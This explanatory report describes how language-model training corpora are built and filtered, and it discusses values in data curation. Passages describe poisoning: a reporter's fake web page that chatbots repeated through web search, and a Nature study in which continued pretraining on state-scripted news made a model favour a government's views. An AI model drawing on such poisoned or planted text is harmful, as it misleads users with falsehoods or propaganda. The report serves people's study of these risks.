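# How AI training data is chosen, and how society's values could be represented in the choice

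## What is training data, and why does choosing it involve values?

Training data is the material an AI system learns from. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it is mostly text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles, forum posts and computer code. Developers gather this material into a corpus, and the model learns grammar, vocabulary and most of its factual knowledge from patterns in it. Image generators learn from captioned images. Data curation means deciding which material to include in a corpus, what to remove, and how much weight to give each part.

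AI practitioners often concentrate on building models and sometimes underestimate how much data collection matters, according to the OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*. But no corpus can hold everything anyone has written, and much of the web is repetitive, broken or promotional, so someone has to choose what to include. That choice affects what information the finished system learns, whose writing style it imitates and how readily it produces abusive text.

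### How a model learns from text

Software first splits the text into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratio differs in other languages. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "she takes her coffee with", a trained model gives "milk" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one.

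Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in the document and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. The total penalty is a sum over all tokens, so a long document counts for more than a short one, and a text that appears seven times counts seven times. The sum doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or decent. If developers want the model to learn more from some texts than from others, they have to adjust the corpus or correct the model later.

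The first and largest stage of this process is pretraining. Most leading companies no longer publish what they use for it, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, releases the full data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, very roughly 4.4 trillion English words. The next stage, which the paper calls midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more selective material, heavy in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, taught it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages do both.

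Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then let it attempt tasks while a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. The Olmo team made two versions from the same base, one that writes out its reasoning before answering and another that replies briefly and directly. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days for the larger Olmo model, and post-training took about 9. A change to the pretraining corpus may therefore show up clearly in a study of a base model but only faintly, or not at all, in a study of a finished chatbot.

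### Common Crawl

Much of the text in published corpora comes from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit that runs a crawler (a program that fetches web pages and collects the links on them) and gives the results away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google. He feared that Google's data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl's November 2026 archive contains 2.2 billion pages. The August 2026 crawl included pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and about a third of the page addresses were new to the archive.

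*A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80% of the tokens used for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have their own crawlers. Almost all developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, or use a version that someone else has filtered, such as Google's C4.

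Common Crawl's staff reject the description of their archive as a copy of the internet. The chief crawl engineer told Baack that it is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses known to exist. A score called harmonic centrality largely determines which addresses get in. Every other domain adds to a domain's score, by one if it links there directly, by a half if the shortest route takes two links, and by a third if it takes three. Domains with high scores are more likely to enter a crawl and have more of their pages fetched. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that a few such settings, including page budgets for each site, score thresholds, and rules for dropping old addresses, limit the quality of every corpus built from the archive.

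Other factors also affect what the crawl contains. The crawler runs from the United States, so websites available in several languages tend to serve it the English version. Facebook has long blocked it, and the New York Times now does too. Such restrictions have spread. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites an audit that found 5% of the tokens in C4 had come under restrictions within a single year, a disproportionate number of them from the best-maintained sources. The crawler also tries not to overload servers, so it collects only some of a large site's pages, even though it gives priority to sites with many links to them. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented as a result.

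None of this yields a sample of what people think. A pollster defines a population and gives each member a known chance of selection, whereas a crawl selects pages, and some people produce far more pages than others. Someone who publishes nothing online contributes nothing, while a retailer may contribute thousands of product descriptions. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the domains in Common Crawl's link graph by how well connected they are. The two least-connected tiers held 99% of domains and about 70% of pages, and consisted of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. Pages like these show what people sell but give little evidence of what they believe about religion or immigration. Some of the text also has no human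 author. The same team estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited.

### From a web page to an answer

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent twenty minutes writing an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were presenting this as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Germain's account in a blog post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), and remarked that all it takes to poison training data is to create a website.

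That is almost certainly the wrong name for what happened. Collecting a corpus, training a new model on it and releasing the model takes longer than a day. Instead, the system searched the web when a user asked the question, placed the text of the pages it found alongside the question, and composed an answer from them. This process is called retrieval, and it did not change the model's parameters. Futurism noted that the model's training data held nothing relevant on the subject, which left Germain's page as the obvious source.

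Retrieval is fast, and it depends on what a search finds. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with her own article and failed. According to Germain, his page had more supporting it by then, including a BBC article that repeated the claim while calling it false. Systems also differ in how they treat what they find, and Claude's answers did not repeat the hoax. If Germain took his page down and the search index was updated, the claim could disappear from the answers without any retraining.

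Pretraining would treat the same page quite differently. A crawler would first have to fetch it, which might not happen for a personal site with few links, and the page would then have to pass the developer's filters. There would also be a delay. Olmo 3, released late in 2025, used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and academic papers collected up to December 2024, so nothing written after those dates could have reached it through those sources. The page would be one document among hundreds of millions and would change the model's parameters very little. Fifty copies at different addresses would change them more, unless the developer spotted the duplicates. The BBC's debunking might well enter the corpus too, in which case the model could learn that the claim was a hoax. If the model did learn the false version, deleting the web page afterward would not change it.

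Post-training seldom uses web pages directly, so the claim would have to enter through a person or another model. A contractor writing an example answer about eating contests might look the matter up and copy what Germain wrote. A person comparing two answers might prefer the one that confidently gives a name to the one that admits ignorance. Developers also use existing models to write examples, and one of those models could repeat the claim. Something similar can happen just before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues made 5.9% of their midtraining mix from Reddit posts recast as questions and answers. Recasting could in principle turn a joke into a plain statement of fact and drop the replies that showed it was a joke. Post-training also influences whether a model that retrieves a lone blog post treats it as reliable or flags it as doubtful.

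When a chatbot repeats a falsehood, the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from web search, post-training or pretraining. To find out, researchers can ask again with web search switched off, test the base model, or look for the text in the training corpus if it is public. Fixing a web search error requires better ranking of results, fixing a post-training error requires better examples, and fixing a pretraining error requires a different corpus and another expensive run.

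### A racist pamphlet

Hardly anyone would defend keeping the hot-dog championship in a corpus as fact. It is harder to decide whether to keep a library's scan of an early twentieth-century pamphlet which argues that people of some race are inferior and should not be allowed to immigrate.

If the developer keeps the pamphlet, training on it makes the model a little more likely to produce its slurs and arguments in similar contexts. The model also learns what such movements claimed, which euphemisms they used and how they presented prejudice as science. A student asking about immigration law in that period needs some of this knowledge, as does a moderator who wants the model to recognise the same phrases in a recent post. Removing the pamphlet avoids teaching the model its prejudice, but also removes some of what would help the model recognise that prejudice. An automatic rule crude enough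 to remove the pamphlet will probably also remove historical writing that quotes it. Baack notes that the list of forbidden words used for C4, which was aimed mainly at pornography, also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

Common Crawl's director told Baack in a 2023 interview that such material should be kept because researchers need it, for example to measure how much hate speech circulates in a country. He thought any controls should be applied when the data is used. This argument is persuasive for an archive but weaker for a training corpus, where no researcher interprets the pages before a model learns from them. Common Crawl also leaves the sorting to developers, who, Baack complains, often use rudimentary tools. Baack grants that offensive material can have a different meaning in another place or time, but does not accept this as a reason for making little effort.

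A developer can choose an option in between, such as keeping one copy of the pamphlet instead of forty, or keeping only editions with a historian's introduction. These choices also set how much the pamphlet counts in training. So does leaving the data alone, because the pamphlet then counts in proportion to the number of copies the crawler happened to find.

### Useful, harmful, representative

Three separate judgements run through decisions like this one, and developers do not always keep them apart.

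One consideration is whether a document is useful, meaning that training on it makes the model better at something. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics, tested each one, fitted equations that predicted test results from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture had a much larger share of pages on science, mathematics and software than before. In a larger trial it improved the average, although results got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks. Usefulness in this sense is whatever the tests measure, so local history or religious argument gains a larger share only if it raises a test score.

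The words in a document may not be enough to determine whether it is harmful. For example, the same team had to remove private information from a collection of academic PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper's author meant to publish them. The team therefore judged each type of document by whether it was "intended for public dissemination", which removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. For hateful or sexual text, developers more often rely on automatic classifiers.

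A corpus is representative if, taken as a whole, it resembles some population of pages, languages or people. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, writes for Common Crawl that its dataset should be "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. In December 2024 Common Crawl began inviting speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses, because English was overrepresented. Even if the dataset matched the open web perfectly, it would not represent the public.

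These judgements can conflict. The pamphlet is harmful, but it is also useful to a historian and quite representative of what some people printed at the time. The Olmo team discarded academic papers that were not in English, which was sensible for building a strong English model but left the world's scholarship poorly represented. Choosing the size of a crawl involves a similar conflict. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would be worse, because it would reach further into lower-ranked pages and bring back more "junk". But small organisations and private individuals do most of their publishing on those pages. AI text is also most common there. Visokay and colleagues put it at 27.5% of pages in the least-connected tier, compared with 11.6% in the best-connected. A deeper crawl would therefore include more people who seldom appear in a corpus, but also more AI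 text.

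## How do developers choose and filter what a model learns from?

Developers turn raw material into a corpus through a series of steps called a pipeline. Programs do almost all the sorting, since nobody could read billions of pages. People decide what the programs look for by writing the rules, picking the example texts and setting the cut-offs.

The web portion of Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for Olmo 3, began as 252.6 billion documents, and 3.15 billion of them were used to train the model. Ettinger and colleagues report how much text was left after nearly every step in between. The chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes the methods behind its Nemotron corpora, which contain far more AI-rewritten text than Dolma 3.

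### Where the material comes from

Most of Dolma 3 comes from 104 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to the end of 2024. To gather academic papers, the team ran its own crawler, AI2Bot, which collected 238 million PDFs. AI2Bot did not bypass paywalls, and it obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, follows "industry-standard practices" on robots.txt, according to the *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic's published report on that model's design, tests and risks.

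Robots.txt is a common but weak way for publishers to opt out of training. Crawlers can ignore the file, and it has no effect on pages they have already fetched. Because Dolma 3 goes back to 2013, a newspaper that began blocking Common Crawl in 2023 could still have ten years of articles in the corpus, unless Common Crawl deleted them from its archive. The newspaper's file also doesn't cover copies of its articles on other websites. Only a site's owner controls its file, so someone who posts on a forum has no say. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people whose writing ends up in training data never consented and don't know it is there.

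Publishers can also sell access to their work, as News Corp and Axel Springer have done by licensing their journalism to OpenAI. Licences affect machine-written text too. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any model trained on their output to have "Llama" in its name. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so they used Qwen3, a model with more permissive terms, to recreate a mathematics dataset that Llama had rewritten.

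Companies that run chatbots also hold their users' conversations. Whether a company trains on them depends on its terms and often on the user's settings. The Olmo team used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, to help train its quality filter.

### From raw pages to English text

A web page arrives as code, with menus, adverts and cookie notices around the text, so an extraction program has to find the part worth keeping. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of ways to build a corpus, found that stricter extraction programs gave better training data. Text is harder to extract from PDFs. The Olmo team converted them with its own text-recognition software and dropped any document where the software failed on more than one page in 250. Language checks and extraction reduced the 238 million PDFs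 to 160 million, and removing near copies, private documents, and files made up largely of tables or numbers left 108 million.

For web pages, the first filter is usually a blocklist of addresses, which is fast because the program doesn't have to read the page. *FLUX* (2026) describes a typical set of four lists. The first contains whole domains. The second contains words that count only when set off by punctuation, and the third contains words that count anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word. The fourth contains milder words, and the program rejects a page only if its address matches two of them. Matching "sex" only as a whole word blocks "free-sex-videos" without also blocking "essex-libraries". In the FLUX data, the domain list removed 12,057 documents and the three word lists together removed 3,284. Blocklists removed about 1% of the Dolma 3 pool.

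Simple rules about length and layout removed far more. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, gives typical limits: a document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, its average word must be 3 to 10 characters long, and no more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point. The Gopher team chose rules that were easy to understand, partly to limit potential bias. But layout rules affect some kinds of writing more than others. Google's C4 corpus dropped every line that did not end in punctuation, which would delete most of an unpunctuated poem or a list of ingredients. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a 15-trillion-token corpus from the company Hugging Face, reports that this rule improved one test score more than any other C4 rule did, but removed about 30% of all tokens. The FineWeb team replaced it with a milder rule that removes a document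 only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation.

Dolma 3 next filters documents by language. A small classifier estimates the probability that a document is in English, and the team kept documents that scored at least 65%. This step removed only 2.4% of the starting pool, partly because earlier rules had removed almost four-fifths of it. Some of those rules may have removed non-English text by accident. For instance, Chinese text has few spaces, so a program that uses spaces to count words may undercount them and reject a Chinese page as too short.

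Developers working in other languages start with much less text than English-language teams, so they can't filter it as strictly. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, reports that 19.2 million (0.83%) of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl archive passed the German filter. Further filters reduced this to under 4 million.

### Removing copies

Web archives contain many copies of the same text. A crawler fetches the same page in different months, newspapers reprint news agency stories, and every page of an online shop has the same footer. The Olmo team removed copies in three passes.

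The first pass computed a hash for each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and kept one document per code. This removed two-thirds of what was left. The second pass looked for near copies by cutting each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and comparing the sets. Similarity is the number of runs two documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Two documents that share 80 of 100 distinct runs have a similarity of 0.8, the level the team aimed to catch. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so a technique called MinHash first finds likely matches from short fingerprints. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each group of matches. The last pass deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 500 English characters), which removed 14% of the remaining text.

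The table shows what was left after each step. Figures marked "about" follow from the percentages that Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Step (web pages in Dolma 3) | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Address blocklist | about 250 billion | 99% |
| Length limits | about 148 billion | 59% |
| Limits on symbols | about 92 billion | 37% |
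| Limits on repetition within a page | about 61 billion | 24% |
| Removal of boilerplate lines | about 54 billion | 21% |
| English only | about 48 billion | 19% |
| Rules about odd sentences | 38.7 billion | 15% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

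Removing every duplicate may lower the quality of the data. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all its archives at once, the 10% of an old archive that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more adverts and meaningless lists of keywords. Pages that appear in many crawls are probably ones that somebody maintains. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each archive. Ettinger and colleagues accept that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they removed the copies and later repeated the documents that a classifier scored highly. This makes a text's weight in training depend less on how many websites copied it and more on its score.

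### How a quality classifier works

The classic example is the quality filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The team trained a simple statistical model to distinguish texts the team trusted from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, based on the words they contained. The trusted texts included Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a collection of pages gathered by following links. The model then gave every Common Crawl page a score between 0 and 1, where a score close to 1 meant that the page looked like the trusted texts.

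OpenAI made the cut-off partly random, because a rigid one would have removed everything unusual. It kept a page with score s if a random number exceeded 1 − s. With the distribution OpenAI used, the chance of keeping the page was (2 − s)^−9. A page scoring 1 was always kept, while the chance was 42% for a page scoring 0.9, less than 3% for one scoring 0.5, and about one in 500 for one scoring 0. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

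The exponent, here 9, determines how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus that used the same kind of filter, reports that the filter kept 59% of documents with an exponent of 1, 24% with 3, and 6% with 9. The Pile's creators chose 3 because it produced a corpus of the size they needed. The same page could therefore pass or fail depending on how much text a developer wanted.

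The classifier measures only how closely a page resembles the reference texts, so nobody has to define quality. The reference texts in OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, were pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times, so Reddit users' taste became part of the standard. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's filter and found that the copy distinguished reference texts from random web pages about 92% of the time. Such a filter will favour people who already write like the reference texts.

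Reference texts have changed since GPT-3, whose filter gave high scores to pages that resembled an encyclopaedia or a book. DataComp-LM compared several filtering methods and had most success with a fast classifier, which it used to keep the top 10% of documents. The classifier's positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The Olmo team used the same two sources and added two sets of chatbot conversations, WildChat and UltraChat. Olmo's filter gives high scores to pages that resemble helpful answers, quite possibly ones written by a chatbot.

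### Language models as graders

A developer can also describe a good page in words and have a language model grade pages against the description. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 follow written instructions to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. Using such a large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team trained a small model to imitate Llama's grades and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens, which still took 6,000 hours of processing on high-end chips. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

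The strict cut-off improved exam scores. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% for a model trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. But the filter also changed the mix of topics in the corpus, increasing the share of education, history and politics and reducing that of business, entertainment and travel.

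The grades reflect the judgement of several groups. Hugging Face staff wrote the instructions, which award points for material "relevant to school curricula" without naming a country. They asked for school-level knowledge because they didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages. Meta trained Llama, which graded pages using those instructions, and the small model approximates Llama's grades. Other teams have since applied the standard to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the original instructions and added only the name of the language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used them to grade 500,000 German documents with a later version of Llama, alongside new instructions for coherence and information value. The grade of a German local-history page may therefore depend on an American company's model and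 on a description of schooling written for English text.

Style also affects graders' scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two NVIDIA classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from failing to passing. Some of the increase may not be error, because the rewriting may have made some texts more useful to learners. Still, favouring this style gives an advantage to people who can write like an encyclopaedia, including propagandists.

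The same researchers asked master's students to grade 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, a big difference when the cut-off is 3 out of 5. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

Developers have mostly added graders to the older classifiers rather than replacing them. Olmo's main web filter still compares pages with reference texts, though Olmo's mathematics and code data came from collections that other teams had filtered for educational value. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers for educational value and informativeness, and sorts pages into five tiers by how well models perform after training on them.

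### Toxicity classifiers and the cost of a cut-off

A harmful page can still get a good quality score. For example, a fluent racist essay looks more like an encyclopaedia article than a garbled shop listing does. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested quality filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention identifiable people. A filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A filter trained on OpenWebText removed 45% and kept 69% of the flagged sentences. Both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, which raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text.

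Developers who want to remove abuse therefore need a separate tool, such as a toxicity classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable and then scores new text. Classifiers disagree a great deal. In the same experiment, with a cut-off of 0.8, Google's Perspective API flagged 459 sentences and a free tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155. A classifier that Ai2 had used for the first Dolma corpus flagged 2,649, and profanity-check agreed with only 36% of its choices. Word lists make cruder mistakes. For one list of supposedly hateful terms, the phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches.

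Ettinger and colleagues describe filtering Dolma 3's web pages with a blocklist of adult sites' addresses, but they don't describe a toxicity classifier. They also sort the pages by topic, and one topic is adult content. In a test, the topic classifier identified only 57.5% of the pages that belonged under that topic.

Every classifier of this kind needs a cut-off. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are abusive. A strict filter that catches 90% of the abusive documents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 9,000 abusive documents and 19,800 others. A laxer filter that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.2% would flag 6,000 abusive documents and 1,980 others.

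| Filter | Abusive documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Abusive documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9,000 | 19,800 | 1,000 |
| Lax | 6,000 | 1,980 | 4,000 |

More than two-thirds of the documents the strict filter removes are harmless. Harmless documents outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate removes many of them. The harmless share of what is removed grows as abuse becomes rarer. If only 0.1% of documents were abusive, the strict filter would remove 900 abusive documents and 19,980 harmless ones.

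Moving from the lax filter to the strict one removes another 3,000 abusive documents and 17,820 harmless ones, about six for each abusive document. A developer should accept that trade only if leaving in one abusive document does more damage than losing six harmless ones, which statistics can't determine. Losing 2% of harmless text may not matter much if the loss is spread evenly across groups, but it matters a lot if most of the lost text was written by a few groups.

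### Weighting the mix

After filtering, developers decide how much each kind of text should count. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality levels. Within each topic, they threw away the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In trials with small models, this worked better than keeping the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% and using each page equally often.

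The team set each topic's share of the training data by test results, so the shares depended on which tests it used. Optimising for coding tests alone produced a mix that was better for code but worse for mathematics than one optimised for mathematics.

Web pages made up 76% of the tokens in Olmo's final pretraining mix, academic PDFs almost 14%, and code about 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied only 0.04%, but the Olmo team added 3 billion tokens of machine-written questions and answers about Wikipedia passages in midtraining. For GPT-3, OpenAI gave extra weight to the sources it considered better. Wikipedia supplied 3% of GPT-3's training text, and the whole encyclopaedia was used more than three times, while less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text was used at all.

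### Synthetic and rewritten text

Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic. Some of it rephrases existing pages, and some is new. To prepare Olmo for a mathematics test, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write 100 variations on each of the 7,500 problems in the test's training set, then write solutions as computer code and as conversations. Sources that the team labels synthetic supplied about 58% of the midtraining mix.

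NVIDIA uses rewriting at a much larger scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset are rephrased text. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the company later switched most of this work from a Mistral model to one from Alibaba, a Chinese company. At first NVIDIA rephrased only its highest-quality pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it also rephrased the next tier down, using five sets of instructions, which added 2.1 trillion tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English. NVIDIA then used a language model to filter one of the resulting datasets again, which removed about 10.6% of its tokens and slightly improved test results.

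Rewriting lets developers use informative but clumsily written pages that they might otherwise discard. However, the model being trained then learns the rewriting model's wording instead of the original writer's, and dialect, humour and signs of doubt could easily be lost. Rewriting also doesn't always help. When the Olmo team tested NVIDIA's synthetic text, only the question-and-answer portion was worth including. Four other kinds, including summaries and lists of facts, did worse than natural text.

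### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers deal with harmful material. They identified eight strategies, which developers often combine.

| Strategy | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on established collections such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, an early Google model |
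| Document seeding | Pick pages by a rule, such as Reddit upvotes | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based filtering | Keep pages that resemble reference texts | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with a high toxicity score | The first Dolma corpus |
| Rules | Remove text that contains listed words | C4 |
| Address blocklists | Remove pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| People in the process | Have people choose websites or label examples | BLOOM, whose organisers held events to choose websites |
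| Safety policy | Apply the company's own definition of harm | Gemini |

Reports on another ten models, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention any such strategy. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that disclosure had declined. The earliest teams paid little attention to harmful text, but around 2021 criticism of large models led several developers to publish both their filters and the results. More recent reports tend to be vague. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers that reduce "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances" but gives little more detail. The researchers inferred this trend from reading the reports, not from a year-by-year count, and they sampled only models that appeared on certain leaderboards or in related papers.

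OpenAI and Anthropic also describe their filtering only in general terms in their 2026 documents. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which European law required, OpenAI confirms that it used Common Crawl. It says that its other public datasets went through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering", and that it filtered out some personal information. That description doesn't define unsafe text or specify how much OpenAI removed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text as sources, and describes its filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean searching for good prose, abuse or instructions for making weapons. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, lists training data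 and methods among the things that Anthropic did not disclose.

Companies have some reason for secrecy, since a good data recipe is a commercial advantage and publishing the exact filter would make it easier to evade. Neither reason seems to rule out publishing error rates or the share of text removed. Ai2 has gone much further by releasing *Dolma 3 Pool*, which contains more than 9 trillion tokens from before the final selection, with web pages sorted by topic and quality score. Anyone with enough storage can check which pages a different cut-off would have kept.

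## Does state propaganda in training data change what chatbots say?

A story from a state news agency will usually get through the filters that developers describe. Its grammar is good, its sentences end in full stops, and it reads like a newspaper article because newspapers print it. None of the filters for Dolma 3 tests whether a government wrote the text.

A model trained on state propaganda might repeat a government's views without any sign of where they came from. The most thorough test so far is *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues. Its six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries, give good evidence that state-written news can shift a model's answers, and weaker evidence about how far it has shifted commercial models. Russia's Pravda network has also caused alarm, but most tests of it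 have measured the effect of web search rather than training data.

### Scripted news in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues studied what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. They chose this term because "propaganda" is often used as an insult. The first of their two collections holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central government. Both commercial and party papers printed these scripts. The second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

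In the first study, the team searched for passages from these collections in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. A program scored pairs of documents by the five-word sequences they shared, much like the search for near copies in Dolma 3. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, which is roughly what two documents with 500 sequences each would score if they shared 100. Two research assistants checked a sample. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

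About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Matches outnumbered documents containing text copied from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 12 to 1 when the team searched for both in the same way. The team also reports a ratio of 41 to 1, but that comparison is a little unfair because it counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site, not copies elsewhere.

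Most of the matching documents shared passages with the state text but did not reprint whole articles, and many were web pages that combined several items. Some of the overlap was standard official phrasing. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web before a crawler collected it.

### What commercial models have memorised

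OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the second study looked for traces of the same text in their models. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage almost word for word, especially if the passage appeared many times in training. The team picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of Chinese CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if changing less than about 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending.

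Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. The team also tested a similar number of phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, and the models completed the state phrases at least as often. The state phrases were also less predictable than these by a statistical measure, so it is unlikely that the models were guessing stock expressions.

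So the phrases were almost certainly in the models' training data. The test can't identify the source, which may have been a blog or a foreign newspaper quoting a Chinese one. The percentages also don't measure how much state media a corpus contains, because the team chose phrases that recur often. And a model can memorise a slogan without favouring it.

### Training a model on scripted news

The ideal experiment would train two large models that differ only in whether their corpora contain state-coordinated text. This would cost far too much, so for the third study Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose corpus contained very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.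 They trained a third on ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed. All versions then received the same post-training in English.

The team asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama model without the extra pretraining and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the retrained model's answer about half the time. It chose the answer from a model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time.

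All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The unscripted articles covered similar events in the same language, so some of the shift must come from how the scripts were written rather than from the Chinese language or the choice of subject. The team also reports how the models answered "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents. The original model and the one trained on web pages said it was. The model trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy and cited "people's democracy", a Communist Party concept.

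The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, though less than Chinese ones.

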